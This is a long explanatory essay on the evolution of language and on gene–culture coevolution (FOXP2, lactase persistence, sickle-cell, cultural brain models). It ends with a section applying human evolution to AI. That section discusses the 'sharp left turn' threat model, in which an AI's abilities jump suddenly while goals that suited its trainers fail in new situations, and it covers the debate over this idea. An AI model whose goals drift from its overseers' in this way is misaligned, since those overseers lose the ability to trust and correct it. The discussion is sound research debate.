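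### How fast a mutation can spread

Even a helpful mutation usually disappears. The first person to carry it may have no children, or may pass on only the other copy of the gene. Two standard approximations give its chance of surviving this early period and the time it then needs to become universal:

chance of surviving ≈ 2s

generations to become universal ≈ (2/s) × ln(2N)

Here s is how much one copy of the mutation increases the number of offspring a person has, and N is the population size. The population has 2N copies of each gene because everyone has two. The mutation takes about half the time to become common and the other half to replace the remaining old copies.

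The table assumes 10,000 people and 25 years to a generation.

| Advantage (s) | Chance of surviving | Generations to become universal | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | About 2,000 | About 50,000 |
| 5% | 10% | About 400 | About 10,000 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 | About 5,000 |

With a 1 percent advantage, the mutation would have to arise 50 times on average before one copy survived. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) use a formula that makes survival about half as likely, because it assumes more random variation in how many children people have.

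A mutation that arose 50,000 years ago and gave a 1 percent advantage would only now be reaching everyone, far too late to explain the spread out of Africa. Klein's hypothesis therefore requires a much larger advantage. Language might well have provided one, but the formulas assume a single, well-mixed population, and a mutation would have taken longer to spread through foraging groups scattered across a continent.

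The formulas also assume that two copies of the mutation help about twice as much as one. But if Merge is all or nothing, one copy must give the full benefit. With a 1 percent advantage, about 99 percent of people would then have the ability after roughly 2,100 generations. The remaining 1 percent would take far longer to disappear, because many people with the ability would still carry one copy of the old version of the gene and pass it on.

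### Language before the separation of living peoples

A child from any population can learn any language. The genetic basis of language must therefore have existed before the ancestors of living peoples separated, or have spread between them later when they mixed.

Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago*, used the first possibility to set a latest date for the capacity for language. The earliest known separation is between the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa and those of everyone else. Miyagawa and colleagues collected 15 genetic studies that estimated its date. The nine that used whole genomes gave a median range of 162,000 to 108,000 years ago, with a midpoint of 135,000. The three studies of Y chromosomes, which men inherit from their fathers, gave a midpoint of 138,000 years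 ago, and the three of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, gave 110,000.

The exact date is uncertain. One study's range was 187,000 to 53,000 years ago and another's was 210,000 to 176,000, and a median across studies gives a study of six people as much weight as one of hundreds. But the midpoint of every range is at least 90,000 years ago, so the separation very probably began long before Klein's mutation.

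Later mixing is a more serious problem for the argument. A mutation with a 1 percent advantage has about a 2 percent chance of establishing itself each time a copy enters a new group. On average, it would take 50 arrivals for one to succeed, or only one arrival every thousand years for 50,000 years. With a 10 percent advantage, it would take about five. Groups could therefore have been almost entirely separate and still have shared a very useful mutation.

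Such a mutation would have left a trace, however. When a new mutation spreads quickly, the DNA next to it spreads too, which geneticists call a selective sweep. Everyone then inherits that stretch of DNA from the person in whom the mutation arose, and geneticists can estimate when that person lived from the small differences that have built up since. In 2016 Swapan Mallick and colleagues searched genomes from 142 populations for such stretches. Apart from mitochondrial DNA and the Y chromosome, they found none where all living people shared an ancestor within about the last 400,000 years.

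This is better evidence against a late mutation than the date of the Khoisan separation, because it holds however much people mixed. It does not completely rule one out, because the survey skipped parts of the genome that are hard to read, and selection could have favored a variant that many people already carried, which would not leave the same trace.

If the capacity for language is at least 135,000 years old, it existed about 85,000 years before the main spread from Africa. Miyagawa and colleagues still think language triggered modern behavior, which they say became routine about 100,000 years ago. They suggest people needed time to use language to organize new kinds of behavior. That is plausible, but it means the capacity alone cannot explain the timing, and how people used it must have mattered too.

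Miyagawa and colleagues also describe the linguist Riny Huybregts's proposal that people had the capacity for language more than 125,000 years ago but at first used it only for thought. If populations began to speak after they had separated, the step that made language useful for passing on knowledge may have been cultural.

### Candidate genes

In 2001 geneticists traced a disorder of speech and grammar in a British family to a damaged copy of FOXP2, a gene that helps control the activity of other genes. The next year Wolfgang Enard, Svante Pääbo and colleagues reported that the human FOXP2 protein differs from the chimpanzee version in two places. They also found signs of a selective sweep at the gene within the last 200,000 years. Stanford Magazine's *RED ALL OVER* (2002) presented this as support for Klein.

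The evidence for a late change at FOXP2 soon weakened. In 2007 researchers found that Neanderthals had both human changes, so the changes probably happened before our ancestors separated from theirs. Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues then examined hundreds of genomes from around the world and found no sign of recent selection at the gene (*No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, 2018). They concluded that the apparent sweep had come from the mix of people in the original sample.

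FOXP2 is still important for speech, but that does not make it the cause of language. A gene can be necessary for speech without being what distinguishes humans from animals that lack language.

Another change near the protein-coding parts of FOXP2 affects how the gene works. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* notes that Neanderthals lacked this change, which almost all living people have. If the few people without it speak normally, it cannot be essential for normal speech. The study raises the possibility that spoken language depended on several such changes, each with a fairly small effect.

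The gene TKTL1 became a candidate in 2022, when Anneline Pinson, Wieland Huttner and colleagues studied its protein, which differs in one place between Neanderthals and nearly all living people. In mouse and ferret embryos, the modern version increased the number of certain stem cells that produce neurons. Human brain organoids, which are small pieces of tissue grown in the laboratory, produced fewer neurons when the researchers gave them the older version.

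Roberto Herai and colleagues objected in 2023 that some living people have the supposedly Neanderthal version of the gene. If those people have ordinary mental abilities, the modern version cannot be necessary for those abilities. The experiments also did not test language, and nobody can count the neurons in a Neanderthal's brain.

The third candidate, NOVA1, affects how cells edit the RNA they copy from genes. In 2021 Cleber Trujillo and colleagues gave organoids the version that Neanderthals had, and the organoids developed differently. Tomislav Maricic and colleagues questioned the result, because gene editing can accidentally delete one copy of a gene, which might have caused some of the differences.

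In 2025 Yoko Tajima, Robert Darnell and colleagues put the human version of NOVA1 into mice. Pups called differently when separated from their mothers, and adult males called differently to females. This is a reason to study NOVA1 further, but mice with the human version of FOXP2 also call differently. FOXP2 turned out not to have had the late selective sweep that made it famous.

None of these experiments shows that a change happened 50,000 years ago. A change that Neanderthals lacked could have happened at any time since our ancestors separated from theirs, half a million years ago or more.

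Brains may have changed even if no single late mutation caused the surge. *The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits* estimated when many human genetic variants first arose, and found one peak between about 2.9 million and 300,000 years ago and another between 300,000 and 2,000 years ago. Variants associated with intelligence and brain structure tended to be younger than those associated with other traits. Researchers find these associations by comparing living people with and without a variant, so the method cannot detect a change that everyone now carries. It also cannot show whether the average person's ability rose. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that the genes affecting the brain had stopped changing.

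### One mutation or several?

De Boer and colleagues granted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions and asked whether one large mutation was more likely than several smaller ones. They separated the chance that a mutation arises from the chance that it spreads. A large mutation has the better chance of spreading, but it is much less likely to arise. In their model, the share of helpful mutations with an advantage greater than s is:

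share = e^(−30s)

About 5 percent of helpful mutations would therefore give an advantage of at least 10 percent, but only one in ten trillion would double a person's number of offspring. If language did eventually double that number, it probably did so through about 15 medium-sized steps, by these figures. Several mutations can spread at once, so the process need not take 15 times as long as the spread of a single mutation.

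The number 30 is uncertain because it comes from a small set of data on viruses. Those data suggested a value between 37 and 53, and de Boer and colleagues chose 30 to favor large mutations. Their assumption of a very large total advantage is a bigger limitation. If the first form of Merge gave an advantage of only 10 percent, one mutation could easily have produced it, and culture could have made it more valuable later. The model is strong evidence against one mutation with an enormous immediate benefit, but much weaker evidence against one with a small initial benefit.

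Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, argue that even if nobody can have half of Merge, it need not have come from one mutation. An ability can be simple to describe without having come from a simple change in the brain. It is also hard to imagine half of counting or half of walking upright, but nobody concludes that either came from one mutation. Martins and Boeckx say they know of no new behavior in any species that came from one mutation.

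Martins and Boeckx also sketch a possible two-step history, without claiming that it happened. People might first have been able to combine separate units, as in {the, bow}, and only later have combined a phrase with a part of itself, as in "what boys eat." The second ability lets a speaker connect words across other connections, which they say takes more memory.

Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, reply that the two steps are two uses of the same operation, Merge. Limiting Merge to separate units would take an extra rule, so the supposed first step is more complicated than Merge. They add that the second use can be easier, because the speaker has to search only the phrase at hand, not the whole vocabulary. Even everyday questions such as "where are you going" need both uses.

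This is a good answer to the two-step history, but it does not establish that a single mutation was enough. Berwick and Chomsky agree that the simplicity of an operation does not in general show how many evolutionary steps it took, and that many steps came before Merge. Their defense is about how linguists should describe Merge. A brain might still have needed several changes before it could perform Merge at all, or might at first have had only enough memory to apply it once or twice in a sentence. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* also objects that Merge combines properties of grammar that could have evolved separately.

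### Gradual language and better teaching

Language could still have been essential to the rise in human capability if it evolved slowly. On this middle view, language and skills such as toolmaking developed together over a very long time, until people could explain things well enough to stop losing so much of what they knew.

Key argues that toolmaking gave an advantage to people who could teach and learn well. Better communication would then have helped techniques spread, encouraged new ones and reduced copying errors. Making a late hand-axe takes a longer and more complex sequence of actions than striking simple flakes, and brain scans show that it uses areas also important for language. Selection for either toolmaking or language may therefore have improved the other. But the scans are of modern people, who have both abilities, so they cannot show which came first.

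A small improvement in teaching could have had a large effect, because in the retention model, keeping slightly more know-how can turn stagnation into exponential growth. The improvement could have come from a genetic change, but also from new words or a clearer grammar, like the grammar children in Nicaragua added to their sign language.

The middle view fits the genetic evidence better than a single late mutation does, but it is harder to test because it is compatible with many different dates and speech leaves no fossils. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that Neanderthals had something like modern language and that it goes back at least half a million years, to the ancestors we share with them. If they are right, having language was not enough for a species to spread across the planet. Modern humans must have used it better, or had some other advantage,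 such as more people to talk to.

Language may also have caused some genetic changes. Once people depended on conversation, children who learned to talk easily would have had an advantage, and genes that helped them would have become more common. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* raises the question, for modern behavior in general, of whether genetic changes caused cultural innovation or followed from it.

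## How genes and culture changed each other

Dairying is the clearest case of a cultural change that came before a genetic one. After infancy, most mammals, including most people, make much less lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk. But in some populations many adults keep making it, a trait called lactase persistence. The trait would have been of little use before people milked animals.

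Researchers call this kind of process gene–culture coevolution. It has four steps:

1. People take up a practice, such as dairying, and pass it on.
2. The practice changes which genes help people survive and have children.
3. Those genes become more common over many generations.
4. People with those genes can make better use of the practice, so it spreads or they come to depend on it more.

The fourth step turns the process into a feedback loop. *Not by Selection Alone* (Kasser, Lala and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers often use the term without requiring that step.

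### Milk, famine and disease

*Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed et al., 2022) analyzed 6,899 traces of animal fat in pottery from 554 sites. Milk use was widespread in Europe from the start of farming. But the earliest known person with the main gene variant for lactase persistence, which lets adults fully digest milk, lived around 4700 BC, and the variant did not become common until about 2000 BC. For thousands of years, most people who used milk could not fully digest it as adults.

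Evershed and colleagues found that milk use predicted the variant's spread no better than assuming equal selection everywhere, though one would expect persistence to have spread fastest where people used the most milk. Lactose also does little harm to healthy people today. In a large British sample, about 92 percent of people without persistence mainly used fresh cow's milk, and persistence had almost no relation to lifespan or number of children.

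Evershed and colleagues suggest that famine and infection strengthened selection for the variant. Diarrhea from lactose is a nuisance to a healthy person but can kill someone who is starving or already losing fluid to an infection. The researchers used population swings as a sign of famine and settlement density as a sign of exposure to disease. The genetic data were 689 times more probable if selection followed population swings than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density. These measures are indirect, though, and sunlight also predicted the variant's spread better than milk use did.

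*Increased calorie gain from lactose digestion could contribute to selection* (Curtis, 2023) offers the simpler explanation that people with lactase persistence get more energy from the same milk. This would also have mattered most when food was short. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* reports that selection near the lactase gene began thousands of years before the persistence variant appeared, which neither explanation accounts for. The earlier selection presumably favored something else.

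Dairying does not always lead to strong selection. Milk is important across South Asia, but according to *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, how common the variant is there depends mostly on how much ancestry people have from Eurasian steppe herders. Only the Toda and the Gujjar, both herding peoples, showed strong selection. Kasser and colleagues note that people can also solve the problem culturally, by fermenting milk into yogurt, which reduces its lactose.

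### Malaria and the sickle-cell variant

The sickle-cell variant changes hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. One copy helps protect a child against malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell disease. *Antagonistic pleiotropy as a widespread mechanism* notes that most people with the disease used to die of it young.

*Lifespan Development Seen through Niche Construction Theory* describes how farming could have made the variant more common. Yam growers in West Africa cut clearings in the rainforest, where water collected and malaria-carrying mosquitoes bred. More malaria meant stronger selection for the variant. Culture affected genes only by changing the landscape. The amount of water that collected also depended on rain and flooding, which the farmers could not control.

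A simple formula shows how farming could change the variant's frequency. Let m be the share of offspring that people with no copies lose because of malaria, and d the share that people with two copies lose because of sickle-cell disease. The variant's share of all copies of the gene settles at:

q = m / (m + d)

If people with two copies never have children, d is 1.

| Loss from malaria (m) | Variant's share (q) | Babies with one copy | Babies with two copies |
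|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 16.5% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 2.8% |

If clearing forest doubled the loss from malaria from 10 to 20 percent, many more babies would inherit protection from the sickle-cell variant, but more than three times as many as before would have sickle-cell disease. The harm from the disease keeps the variant from becoming universal, however long selection continues.

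It is less certain that farming started this process. *Evolutionary history of sickle-cell mutation* supports a single origin in Africa, and *Genetic comparison of sickle cell anaemia cohorts* reports two estimates of its date, about 7,300 years ago and about 22,000 years ago, the second well before farming. According to *Malaria shaped human spatial organization for the past 74 thousand years*, the climate had already made the risk of malaria extremely high about 13,000 years ago, before farming and herding came about 8,000 to 7,000 years ago. Farming may therefore have strengthened selection that was already under way.

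### Hands, teeth and guts

Drinking milk and exposure to malaria changed the genes of people whose bodies were already modern. Key argues that culture had been shaping the body for millions of years before that. No DNA survives from most of that period, so the evidence comes from fossils and from experiments on living people and animals.

| Trait | Proposed cultural influence | Evidence | Main uncertainty |
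|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Making and using stone tools | Experiments and fossils | Whether the hands or the tools changed first |
| Teeth and jaws | Cutting and pounding food | Experiments and fossils | One group apparently made tools but kept large teeth |
| Gut | Learned ways of getting richer food | Smaller guts about 2 million years ago | Which foods and practices mattered |
| Shoulders | Learned throwing | Fossils show when shoulders changed | Key calls the proposed mechanism "logical conjecture" |
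| Upright walking | Carrying tools and food | Mostly timing | Key says the same, and walking came before any known flaked tools |
| Brain | Toolmaking, hunting and teaching | Fossils, brain scans and training experiments | Living people already have language and modern brains |

In experiments, people with stronger grips and longer fingers cut more efficiently with stone flakes. This makes selection for better hands plausible, but it doesn't show that ancient people with such hands had more children. A hand bone from 1.42 million years ago has a small projection that steadies the joint at the base of the middle finger, which would have helped people hold large hand-axes. But the hand-axes are older than the bone, so Key cannot tell whether the projection made them possible or evolved because people used them.

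Toolmaking does not explain every useful feature of the hand. Our thumbs are long compared with our fingers, which helps us grip small objects, but our ancestors probably had these proportions before they made stone tools. Differences in these proportions among living people also have little effect on how well they use stone tools.

The evidence on teeth is stronger. Slicing and pounding meat and plants greatly reduces the chewing they need, and teeth became smaller from *Australopithecus*, an earlier group of hominins, to *Homo*. Smaller teeth would in turn have made people depend more on preparing their food. But *Paranthropus*, a related group with huge teeth and jaws, apparently made tools too, so toolmaking alone was not enough to shrink teeth.

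A better diet may also have allowed the gut to shrink, leaving more energy for the brain. Henrich told Harvard Magazine that cooking explains our small stomachs and short colons, because it partly digests food before we eat it. But guts were already shrinking 2.0 to 1.8 million years ago, and the earliest convincing evidence of cooking is about 780,000 years old. Either people cooked much earlier than we can show, or something else, such as more meat or better tools, started the shrinking.

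### When culture makes brains grow

Brains use a lot of energy and develop slowly. Richerson and Boyd describe a "grey ceiling", a brain size at which a species would reproduce so slowly that it would risk extinction. They think human ancestors got past it because learned skills and help from others let mothers raise large-brained children.

According to the cultural brain hypothesis, brains evolved mainly to acquire, store and use knowledge, whether an animal discovers it alone or learns it from others. Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated this for up to 200,000 generations, starting with 50 groups of 10 individuals. Individuals could learn by themselves or from a parent, and later from more knowledgeable members of their group. Brain size and the tendency to learn from others could both evolve.

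The simulation assumes that large brains are costly but can hold more knowledge, and that knowledge improves survival. If b is brain size and a is the amount of knowledge, which cannot exceed b, then:

chance of dying young = (b² / 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

The term λ measures how much knowledge helps survival in a particular environment. With b = 50, an individual who knows nothing has a 25 percent chance of dying. If λ is 1, filling the brain with knowledge reduces this to about 9 percent. Even when the brain is full, the risk of death rises with its size, so larger brains can spread only because knowledge has other benefits. In the simulation, individuals who know more usually have more offspring, and groups that know more can support more members.

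In most runs, individuals continued to learn mainly by themselves. In a few, brains and knowledge kept increasing each other until the average individual knew more than one individual could plausibly work out alone. Muthukrishna and colleagues set this limit at a less than 0.1 percent chance of discovering that much without learning from anyone. Four conditions made it more likely:

- Learners copied very accurately. If everyone started out learning only alone, copying had to preserve nearly all of a teacher's knowledge.
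- Individual learning was good enough to produce something worth copying, but not so good that copying was pointless.
- Knowledge greatly improved survival.
- Knowledgeable individuals had somewhat more offspring than others, but not vastly more. If a few individuals had most of the offspring, the group lost the variation that would have let social learning spread.

These conditions are narrow, which could explain why many animals learn from each other but only humans accumulated so much culture. Muthukrishna and colleagues also compared their simulated species with real primates. A correlation of 1 means that two traits always rise together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

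| Traits compared | Simulated species that learn mostly from others | Simulated species that learn mostly alone | Real primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | −0.23 | 0.69 |
| Brain size and length of youth | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.61 |
| Group size and length of youth | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.57 |

The first two results fit primates well. The other two are in the right direction but much too weak, perhaps because the simulation measured an extra stage of learning rather than years of youth. All these patterns were known before the simulation, and rival theories also predict that animals in larger groups will have larger brains. The more distinctive prediction is that this relationship should be weak in animals that learn little from each other, which seems to be true of hoofed mammals and carnivores.

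*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* uses a separate model to explore a similar process. It argues that almost any learned skill could drive the process, from toolmaking to attracting mates, provided the skill is mentally demanding, is of little use when copied badly, and helps people have children. This makes the idea flexible but hard to test against one particular history.

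If the hypothesis is right, cultural growth cannot be separated from innate ability over most of human evolution. In the simulation, brains that grew because of social learning also became better at solving problems alone.

### Did brains keep changing in our own species?

Brains can change in shape as well as size. In 2018 Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz compared the insides of 20 fossil skulls of *Homo sapiens*. The oldest, from about 300,000 years ago, held brains as large as ours but longer and lower. Brains gradually became rounder, and their shape reached the range seen in people today between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

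The change in skull shape overlaps with the spread from Africa, which is a problem for the view that brains had stopped changing by then. But nobody knows whether a rounder brain works better. Christoph Zollikofer and colleagues argued in 2022 that changes in the face, perhaps related to diet, could have altered the skull's shape without any important change in the brain. The claim that brains had stopped changing could therefore still be true.

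Ancient DNA gives a much more detailed record of recent selection. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They tested whether each genetic variant became steadily more or less common over time, beyond what migration and chance would explain. They found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome and estimate thousands more.

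The median strength of selection, s, was 0.86 percent. A variant's odds are its frequency divided by the frequency of the alternative, and in the model, selection multiplies these odds by about e^(s/2) each generation. At the median strength, with 29 years to a generation, a variant would rise from 10 percent to about 33 percent in 10,000 years, which is a substantial change but would still leave it less common than the alternative.

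Many of the strongest changes affected immunity, and selection on immune and metabolic traits intensified in the Bronze Age. New diets, larger populations and closer contact with animals could all have contributed. Selection also changed direction. One variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost zero to about 9 percent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 percent, perhaps because the diseases people faced had changed.

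Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, found only 31 clear cases of selection across five regions of the world, 24 of them in Europe. They studied fewer people and used a stricter threshold, and they too suspect that many weaker cases exist. The exact count is therefore uncertain, but both studies found that selection continued after farming began and often varied in strength.

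### Genes associated with test scores

Akbari and colleagues also looked at traits that many genes affect slightly. They added up the variants that predict a trait in people today and tracked the total over time. The total that predicts intelligence test scores rose by 0.74 standard deviations in 10,000 years, and the total that predicts years of schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the change happened more than 2,000 years ago.

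It would be a mistake to read this as a 0.74 standard deviation rise in intelligence. Suppose the predictor accounts for 10 percent of the variation in test scores today. The corresponding change in IQ would be:

0.74 × √0.10 × 15 ≈ 3.5 points

The predictor misses many relevant variants, so the full genetic change could be several times larger. It could also be smaller, because selection may have favored something else that the same variants affect. For example, many of the variants that predict higher test scores also predict a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. The predictor is also based on data from modern societies, whereas nobody went to school for most of the period.

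The result for schooling is unlikely to come entirely from mistakes about ancestry, because Akbari and colleagues found it again with predictors built from East Asian data and, less clearly, with predictors built from comparisons within families. But they found no sign of selection on variants that predict brain volume.

This is the best direct evidence against the strict claim that the brain has not changed in the last 10,000 years, though it covers only one part of the world and does not show which abilities changed, if any did. The possible genetic change is also far slower than the cultural change. Even a genetic gain of 17 IQ points over 10,000 years would add less than 0.1 points in 50 years, while full-scale IQ scores rose by about 14 points over a typical 50-year period in the last century.

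### Was genetic change too slow to matter?

Genetic change almost certainly does not explain the rise in human capability over the last few centuries. At the median strength of selection that Akbari and colleagues found, a variant with a frequency of 10 percent would reach only about 10.3 percent in 200 years, which is too small a change to explain steam engines or computers.

The rise of farming and cities took longer, so genes had more time to change. But Colbran and colleagues note that people developed both independently in different parts of the world. A genetic explanation would need similar changes in separate populations, or an older change that they all shared. The best-understood genetic changes since farming began involve digestion, skin color and resistance to disease. These changes helped people live with farming, and may have helped it spread in places, but they are unlikely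 to have caused it.

Steady selection in one direction also accounts for only about 2 percent of recent changes in the frequency of genetic variants, according to Akbari and colleagues. Most of the rest came from migration, chance and fluctuating selection. Culture influences these too. Kasser and colleagues suggest that the Kula ring, a ceremonial exchange network among islands near New Guinea, may have shaped the islanders' genes by bringing people from different islands together.

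The slow-selection claim is still wrong in its strongest form, because dairying and crowded settlements lasted long enough for selection to respond. Selection may also have changed how people behaved. A gene variant that makes alcohol harder to process became common in East Asia. It tends to make drinking unpleasant and lowers the risk of alcoholism. Colbran and colleagues found that selection for the variant strengthened between 150 and 100 generations ago. Some researchers think brewing from farmed rice caused this selection. If so, a new cultural practice led to a genetic change that later discouraged drinking.

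Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood, of the University of Maine, argue that culture is taking over from genes as the main way people adapt, because it usually solves a problem before natural selection can. Eyeglasses reduce the disadvantage of poor eyesight, and cesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died. They also think people increasingly depend on what their society knows and provides, more than on their own biology.

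Yogurt fits the view that culture can weaken natural selection, since it lets people without lactase persistence eat dairy products more easily. The decline in selection for persistence in Europe over the past 100 generations or so fits too, although less famine or disease could also explain it. But the intensified selection of the Bronze Age suggests that cultural change has also created new selection. Selection has continued in modern times. In Iceland over the last century, it acted against variants associated with more schooling, the reverse of the long-term trend in Europe and the Near East.

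## What human history implies for AI

The sharp left turn hypothesis predicts that an AI system's abilities will grow suddenly and that its good behavior will not last through that growth. Human history could support one of these predictions without supporting the other.

### The argument from human evolution

Soares notes that people use machines to fly higher and faster than any bird and to move heavier loads than any other animal, though natural selection never prepared them for this. Soares expects that some team will likewise train an AI system that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats.

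MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He also explains why an AI's abilities should carry over to new situations better than its good motives do. Someone with a false belief makes predictions that fail, which pushes them toward the truth. Nothing similar corrects a goal that suited the trainer in every training situation but leads to unwanted behavior in new ones.

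If, as the inner-loop account holds, learning gave human brains new abilities far faster than natural selection did, an AI system that learns for itself might likewise gain abilities faster than its training provides them.

### Pope's reply

Pope's 2023 reply accepts that brains outpaced selection but says that the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks. He argues as follows:

1. Animals learn a great deal, but nearly all of it dies with them, so only genes carry improvements forward.
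2. Human culture let some of that learning persist. Because brains learn much faster than genes change, keeping even a little of it made knowledge grow much faster.
3. AI developers do not throw learning away like this. They spend most of their computing power on training one large model, not on millions of small ones that they then delete.
4. The human jump is therefore no reason to expect a jump in AI.

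The first two premises restate the accumulation claim and add a mechanism, and the cases of stranded explorers and Nicaraguan signers fit them well. The third premise describes AI development around the time of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubted that all the preparatory work combined used as much computing power as the final training run.

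Developers trained each new AI model from scratch, but reusing the training of earlier models would not have helped much, because each model used several times more computing than the last. If each model uses ten times as much computing as its predecessor, all the earlier models together use about 11 percent as much as the newest.

### Counting brain updates

To show how large the wasted resource was, Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments, or updates, every second for a generation of 20 years:

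2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, the culture still gets about 126,000 updates per generation, while natural selection makes one. Pope rounds the figure down and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

The multiplication is right, but it treats a brain update and a generation of selection as equal steps. At two updates a second, 126,000 updates take 17.5 hours. The estimate assumes that each person leaves behind 17.5 hours' worth of learning, and that a generation of selection achieves as much as one person learns in half a second. Neither number comes from data. Pope thinks a brain update probably achieves more than a generation of selection, but an update changes one person slightly, while selection tests the genes of an entire population.

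Observed differences in speed are much smaller than Pope's figure of 100,000. People spread over the land about 300 times faster than a typical group of mammals would have, and over a thousand years artifacts change nearly six times as fast as animals' bodies. These figures don't measure knowledge, so they can't replace Pope's. But if culture had worked 100,000 times faster than selection from the start, it would be hard to explain why hominins who were probably accumulating knowledge 600,000 years ago took so long to spread across the planet. Pope's argument still works without that number, because it needs only the much safer assumption that brains learn far faster than genes change.

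### Did animals already pass on what they learned?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputes the first premise. Animals already had several ways to pass on information without changing their genes. Parents teach their young or let them watch, mothers' hormones affect offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. In two areas of the monkey brain, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, which suggests a large capacity for imitation. Kulveit finds it suspicious that so many channels could have evolved while an enormous gain remained unused.

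Pope answered that the earlier channels were full, meaning that they no longer passed on more with each generation. A young chimpanzee benefits from what its mother knows, but she knows about as much as chimpanzee mothers did long ago. Human culture gives each generation a bigger head start than the last. This answer fits the evidence from other animals, whose traditions improve a little or not at all, but it doesn't explain why human culture began to accumulate.

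Kulveit suspects that culture did more than let people pass on more information. Ideas compete for room in people's heads, and the successful ones persist after the people who hold them die. That makes culture itself a search process, running in many brains at once. Like an epidemic, it might have taken off when each idea began to reach more than one new person on average, and it then found fire, symbolic language and trade. If evolution produced a second powerful search process by accident, AI developers might do the same.

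To show how suddenly capability could rise, Kulveit imagines a world in which anyone who repeats a certain string of 128 bits can cast a useful spell. Our ancestors could have had plenty of capacity to learn 128 bits without knowing the right ones. An observer who measured only their capacity would not have predicted the jump.

Kulveit's most serious objection is that later evolution has obscured how cumulative culture began. Children today are extraordinarily good at learning from others, but thousands of generations of living with culture could have made them so, which means we can't infer from their ability what started the process. Pope's conclusion depends on understanding the mechanism, and the archaeological record doesn't yet show whether larger populations, better language or changes in the brain brought knowledge to the point where it could keep growing.

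### Can an explained jump still be evidence?

Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. He says other carmakers can learn nothing from its accidents. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replies that if the most successful carmaker in the world did this, we should trust carmakers less.

Mowshowitz also argues that if civilization had taken millions of years of steady progress, and people had consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes, that history would surely have made us less worried about AI. He concludes that our actual history should make us more worried, even if only slightly.

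He is right about the logic, but the size of the effect depends on how well culture explains the jump in human capability. Suppose there are two theories about powerful learners. On the first, sudden jumps are typical, and humans had a 60 percent chance of making one even without special help from culture. On the second, jumps are rare, and the chance was 20 percent. If cultural accumulation was enough to guarantee a jump, both theories predict it equally well.

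| Confidence that culture was enough to guarantee a jump | Chance of a human jump if jumps are typical | Chance if jumps are rare | Effect on the odds that jumps are typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 20% | Multiplied by 3 |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | Multiplied by 1.33 |
| 90% | 96% | 92% | Multiplied by 1.04 |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence holds only if we are completely sure of his explanation. If we are nearly sure, evolution provides very little. There is good evidence that people depend on accumulated knowledge, but much less about what made it start growing so fast, so the jump in human capability should probably still count as some evidence.

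Other readers thought culture might also boost AI's capabilities. One pointed to the scientific revolution, when people began to get far more use out of the knowledge they already had. This reader suspected that once an AI system understands things deeply enough, everything it has read on the internet will suddenly become more useful to it, whereas early humans had no such store of knowledge to draw on.

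On the other hand, language models have always trained on human writing, and the amount of that writing grows slowly, so their ability to use it could improve gradually. Developers can also use today's models to choose better training material for the next ones, which would spread the improvement over several generations.

### What natural selection favored

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made a different argument against the analogy, which doesn't depend on exactly how the human jump happened. Among the ancestors of chimpanzees, selection did not particularly favor technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture, partly because an individual gains very little by passing knowledge to the next generation. A simple change that would have made apes much better at these things could therefore have gone unused for millions of years.

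Christiano expects smooth progress in whatever a process selects for, but allows for sudden changes in everything else. AI developers continually select for usefulness, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives the example of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra and seems to improve suddenly, but only because they had already learned the necessary mathematics over years of doing physics.

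Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, finds this argument plausible but far from conclusive. He gives only a 30 percent chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. For example, most AI researchers once dismissed neural networks after a critical book, *Perceptrons*. Culture may also become useful abruptly, regardless of what selection favors. Raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90 to 95 percent doubles the expected length of a chain of learners, from 10 people to 20.

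In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that the human case reveals something about minds regardless of what selection favored. A fairly small genetic change to an ape's brain opened up a huge range of abilities. Brains that evolved for chipping hand-axes and outwitting rivals could design a nuclear plant once people had the necessary knowledge, which they gained without needing a new kind of brain. If such a change came about in evolution without anyone looking for it, AI developers might find one too.

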